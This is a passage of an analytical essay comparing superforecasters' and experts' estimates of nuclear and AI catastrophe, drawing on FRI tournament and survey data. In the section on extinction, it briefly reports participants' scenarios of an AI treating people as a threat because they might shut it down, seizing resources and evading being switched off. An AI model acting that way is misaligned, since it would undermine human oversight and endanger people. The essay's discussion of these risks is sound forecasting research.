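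The nuclear questions that reached their deadlines at the end of 2024 could hardly have shown whether superforecasters or nuclear experts were more accurate. Superforecasters had given a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then, and the four nuclear experts who answered had given 2%. No one used a nuclear weapon. Both groups' median forecast for the number of nuclear-armed countries was nine, which was correct. The superforecasters' median forecast for the number of warheads was closer to published totals than the forecast of the only expert who answered, but the expert may have been counting fewer kinds of weapon.

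#### Why quiet years settle so little

A simple way to compare two forecasts is to divide the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened. If 2030 ends without a nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.5% and the nuclear experts 99%. The ratio is

0.995 / 0.99 ≈ 1.005

Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should then put the chance that the superforecasters are right at 50.1%. At the yearly rates implied by the forecasts for 2100, it would take nearly 1,300 years without a catastrophe to favour the superforecasters by two to one. A catastrophe before the end of 2030 would favour the experts by two to one.

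The question about a weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 will not do much to show which group was more accurate. Their forecasts were only half a percentage point apart, so if no such attack occurs, the ratio will again be about 1.005. Bolder forecasts are easier to test, though a single result still leaves a lot of doubt. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the forecast was right. The result favors a rival forecast of 5% by only 1.19 to 1.

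The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) says that checking such forecasts properly would require many uses of nuclear weapons and many near misses. It also recounts a forecast from the autumn of 2022, as the tournament was ending. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew across the river before they could be encircled, so nobody can say whether 50% was a good estimate.

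#### A 25-year test of nuclear experts

Forecasters can learn more from questions about many countries, only some of which change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

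Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues had worried that specialists would exaggerate dangers in their own field, since alarming forecasts make their work seem more important. They expected such exaggeration to reduce specialists' advantage without removing it.

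This is the best evidence for giving nuclear experts extra weight, but it is limited. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and a specialist was anyone with postgraduate training in a relevant subject who regarded the topic as central to their work. The generalists were not superforecasters. The result also depended on which events happened. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out.

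Knowing which governments want nuclear weapons is a different skill from judging how often deterrence will fail. In the 1997 study, the median forecast that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 was 29% among 11 nuclear experts and 30% among 23 non-experts. Nuclear experts do not always give higher forecasts than other people, although these non-experts had no record of exceptional accuracy.

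### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The tournament's 13 nuclear specialists were too few to represent their profession. In 2024 FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Williams and colleagues asked respondents for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

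Williams and colleagues recruited the experts through nuclear-policy organisations, staff pages and lists of report authors. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them and two who would not. Experts needed five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified. Recruiting this way makes it harder to attribute the experts' higher forecasts to the effective altruists who were so common in the tournament's sample. The experts may still have been more worried than their profession as a whole, since they chose to take part in a survey about nuclear catastrophe. The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the two parts of the survey, compared with about seven and a half for the median expert, so rushing does not explain the superforecasters' lower forecasts.

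The lower death toll also casts doubt on nuclear winter as the main source of the disagreement. Even in the smallest war between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues modelled, the explosions alone kill more than 10 million people, so forecasters who rejected nuclear winter completely could still expect many nuclear wars to kill that many. Yet the experts' median was five times the superforecasters'. Part of the disagreement seems to be about how likely war is. The experts gave a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1.8%. The median participant thought such a conflict would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

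#### How stable are the numbers?

The two surveys can be compared only roughly, because the tournament asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many deaths as the 2024 survey required. The tournament's forecasts for 2050 imply a yearly risk of 0.12% according to nuclear experts and 0.063% according to superforecasters. Over the roughly 21 years from the 2024 survey to 2045, these rates give risks of about 2.5% and 1.3%.

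The experts' answers are compatible. A 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths and a 2.5% chance of roughly 800 million would mean that about half of the disasters that kill at least 10 million people kill roughly 800 million. That proportion is high, but a forecaster who expects nuclear winter could defend it. The superforecasters' answers are inconsistent. The 2024 group gave a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths, while the tournament's rate implies a 1.3% chance of roughly 800 million, even though any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million.

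Allowing for wars of intermediate size makes the discrepancy much larger. If one in four nuclear wars that killed 10 million people went on to kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' 2022 rate would imply about a 5% chance of the broader event, five times the 2024 figure, and the experts' 2022 rate would imply about 10%, twice what experts said in 2024. Two years without a nuclear war cannot justify changes of this size.

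The 2024 superforecasters may not have been the same people as in 2022, so no individual has necessarily contradicted themselves. The tournament's participants had also seen earlier estimates and spent months discussing threats to humanity, whereas the 2024 survey covered only nuclear weapons and had no debate between teams. Nobody knows how much each of these differences mattered, but together they may have changed the superforecasters' answer by more than the twofold gap between the groups' forecasts of catastrophe in 2022. Experts gave the higher figure both times, so the direction of the disagreement is more trustworthy than its size. Asking one group of forecasters about both death tolls would show whether the inconsistency came from different people or from the way FRI asked the questions.

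## How the nuclear forecasts compare with the AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the same two questions about AI as about nuclear weapons, with the same death tolls and dates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports medians for 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts, 29 of whom answered the question about extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
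|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Experts' median forecasts were higher for AI on both questions.

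Superforecasters and experts both considered nuclear weapons a greater risk than AI by 2030, but AI a greater risk by 2050 in some of their forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, 50 times their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe. They also thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was more likely to do so by 2050. The experts' median forecasts for catastrophe by 2030 were 1% for nuclear weapons and 0.35% for AI. For 2050, they were 3.4% for nuclear weapons and 5% for AI.

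The superforecasters' forecast of extinction from AI was about three times their nuclear forecast for 2050 and about five times for 2100. Hadshar describes the gap as roughly tenfold and adds that Toby Ord agreed with the superforecasters on such ratios, but Ord's figures, 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, differ by a factor of 100.

### Two sets of experts

The experts' ranking combines forecasts from different groups, with AI specialists judging AI and nuclear specialists judging nuclear weapons. Each group may overestimate the risk it studies, because people who think a technology is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers. If one group overestimated its risk more than the other did, the ranking could be misleading.

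Specialists' forecasts for fields other than their own offer a partial check. Experts from outside the nuclear field gave median forecasts of 8% for nuclear catastrophe and 0.19% for nuclear extinction. Many of them were probably AI specialists, the largest group of experts in the tournament. If AI specialists shared those medians, they thought AI was one and a half times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and about 16 times as likely to cause extinction. Using the nuclear specialists' own extinction forecast instead lowers the second ratio to 5.5. Hadshar reports no separate AI forecast from nuclear specialists, who would have had less professional reason to rate AI highly.

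### Did the groups agree most about nuclear war?

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it said that the two groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. The percentage-point gap was wider for AI than for nuclear war, but the groups differed even less on extinction from natural causes.

Percentage points make any disagreement about small probabilities look minor. If one person gives an event a 0.001% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they differ by less than a tenth of a point, but the second thinks the event is a hundred times as likely. Points are the better measure for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. Ratios better show how much two groups' views differ. Measured by ratios, the groups were still much closer on nuclear catastrophe than on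 AI catastrophe. On extinction by 2100, however, the ratios were 7.4 for nuclear and 7.9 for AI, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of 13 and 29 experts.

The gaps between experts and superforecasters are nearly equal only for 2100. For 2050, the AI experts' extinction forecast was 37 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' was 12 times. For 2030, the ratios were 200 and 20. AI experts expected dangerous systems much sooner than superforecasters did. There was no similar disagreement about nuclear weapons because they already existed.

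The individual forecasts also support FRI's statement. About 160 participants answered each extinction question. Excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for nuclear extinction by 2100 ran from about one in 140,000 to about 4%. For AI they ran from roughly one in a million to 37%. Expressed as yearly risks, the top of the AI range was about 490,000 times the bottom, compared with 5,800 times for nuclear weapons. The highest forecast was 92% for AI and 50% for nuclear weapons. Eight of the ten people who put the chance of nuclear extinction at zero were superforecasters, as were six of the seven who did so for AI.

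Opinions on AI were so scattered that the median depends heavily on who is asked. Hadshar gives separate figures for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in this top fifth had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The five AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Five people are too few to put much weight on, but the twelvefold difference is a reason not to treat 3% as the settled view of the field.

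### Why AI catastrophes seemed likelier to end in extinction

The superforecasters' medians imply roughly an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to human extinction, and the AI experts' medians imply 25%. For a nuclear catastrophe, the corresponding figures are 1.9% for superforecasters and 6.9% for nuclear experts.

A nuclear war does its damage through the explosions and the winter that follows, whereas an AI system with its own aims might go on harming the survivors. Participants who gave high AI forecasts argued that such a system could treat people as a threat because they might shut it down, or could use up resources that people need to live. One team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another suggested that a system running on heat-producing servers might cool the planet. New Zealand and Antarctica offer some refuge from a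 war in the Northern Hemisphere but would not protect people from changes like these.

Participants with low forecasts replied that killing the last few thousand people would still be extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which humans have never needed to exterminate. Armed forces would also fight back while an AI was still trying to take control of mines and factories. Living somewhere remote would help people survive an AI that attacked only its rivals, but would do little to protect them if the AI made the air unbreathable. The superforecasters' figure of 18% suggests that they took both possibilities seriously.

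The two risks also overlap. Some participants thought AI might cause a catastrophe by starting a nuclear war, for instance after overconfident armed forces used it in strategic planning. Such a war would meet the tournament's definition of a nuclear catastrophe and could plausibly also count as an AI catastrophe, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

### Dividing money and researchers

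Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

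Hadshar suggests that participants thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin. Governments already spend money on managing nuclear risk, so another $10,000 might do more good elsewhere, but this would not matter if all spending started from zero. Both groups did give AI its smallest percentage on the $50 billion question. However, superforecasters had put AI first on the same question before the tournament, so its wording cannot explain why they switched. They may have learned something from the debates, or a different set of superforecasters may have answered the second survey.

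The superforecasters' own forecasts could justify either order. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a share x of humanity, and that x is the same for both risks. The expected share of humanity killed by 2100 is then

AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × x

Nuclear weapons: 0.074% + 3.93% × x

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply equal expected deaths from nuclear weapons and AI if a catastrophe short of extinction kills about 14% of humanity in either case. If it kills more, expected deaths are higher for nuclear weapons. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 10%, and a severe nuclear winter could kill far more than 14%, so a simple count of expected deaths probably favours spending on nuclear risk. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent has reason to put AI first, because the superforecasters thought AI more likely to cause extinction.

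### AI progress since 2022

Participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

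Large language models also beat expectations on three benchmarks, MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores the models achieved, and experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across all four questions, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

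The olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1, whereas reaching the end of 2030 without a nuclear catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' nuclear forecast by only 1.005 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence for the experts' view, because all four results probably reflect the same surprise, the rapid general improvement of language models.

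More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

#### What the errors mean for the risk estimates

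Forecasting extinction from AI requires judging when very capable systems will arrive and what they will do. The superforecasters' record so far gives reason to doubt their judgement about timing. After the tournament, their median chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 was only 13%. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly.

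In the same survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% without it. Among AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. Superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore have reason, based on their own answers, to raise their estimates about fourfold, but their median would still be a sixth of the experts'. An olympiad medal is little evidence of whether 1% or 6% is the better estimate of the extinction risk once AGI arrives.

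The correction could still change which risk ranks higher. If the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe also rose about fourfold, it would go from 2.13% to roughly 9%, well above their 4% for nuclear weapons. This is only an illustration, since Hadshar gives no forecast of catastrophe that assumes AGI, but it is a good reason to be wary of citing the superforecasters to show that nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

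Such errors would affect the nuclear forecast less, because it depends mainly on arsenals, deterrence and the effects of soot. They could still matter, since better AI could change the nuclear balance. One team thought AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, make it less feasible, or have little effect.

The 22 people whom FRI later brought together to debate AI disagreed far less about its progress than about its risks. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but their estimates of extinction risk over the same period differed 250-fold. FRI also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. It expected the best of them to narrow a gap of roughly 25 percentage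 points by about one point.

The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance by 2030. Unlike a high score in mathematics, it would be relevant to how AI systems might escape human control.

#### Newer AI forecasts

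The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

Despite their greater expectations, the panel's experts forecast no higher chance of catastrophe than the tournament's AI experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with 0.35% and 5% in the tournament. The new forecast for 2030 covers about half as many years, so it implies a somewhat higher yearly risk, but the forecast for 2050 is lower both in total and per year. The panel included different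 experts, among them economists and people in industry, so the lower forecast doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as in the tournament as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The nuclear experts' 2022 forecast of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe falls between the two.

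FRI also calculated AI's share of each expert's total forecast of catastrophe. The median share was about 30% if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Experts who expect slow progress therefore tend to see most of the danger this century in nuclear weapons, pathogens and other threats, while those who expect rapid progress tend to see most of it in AI.
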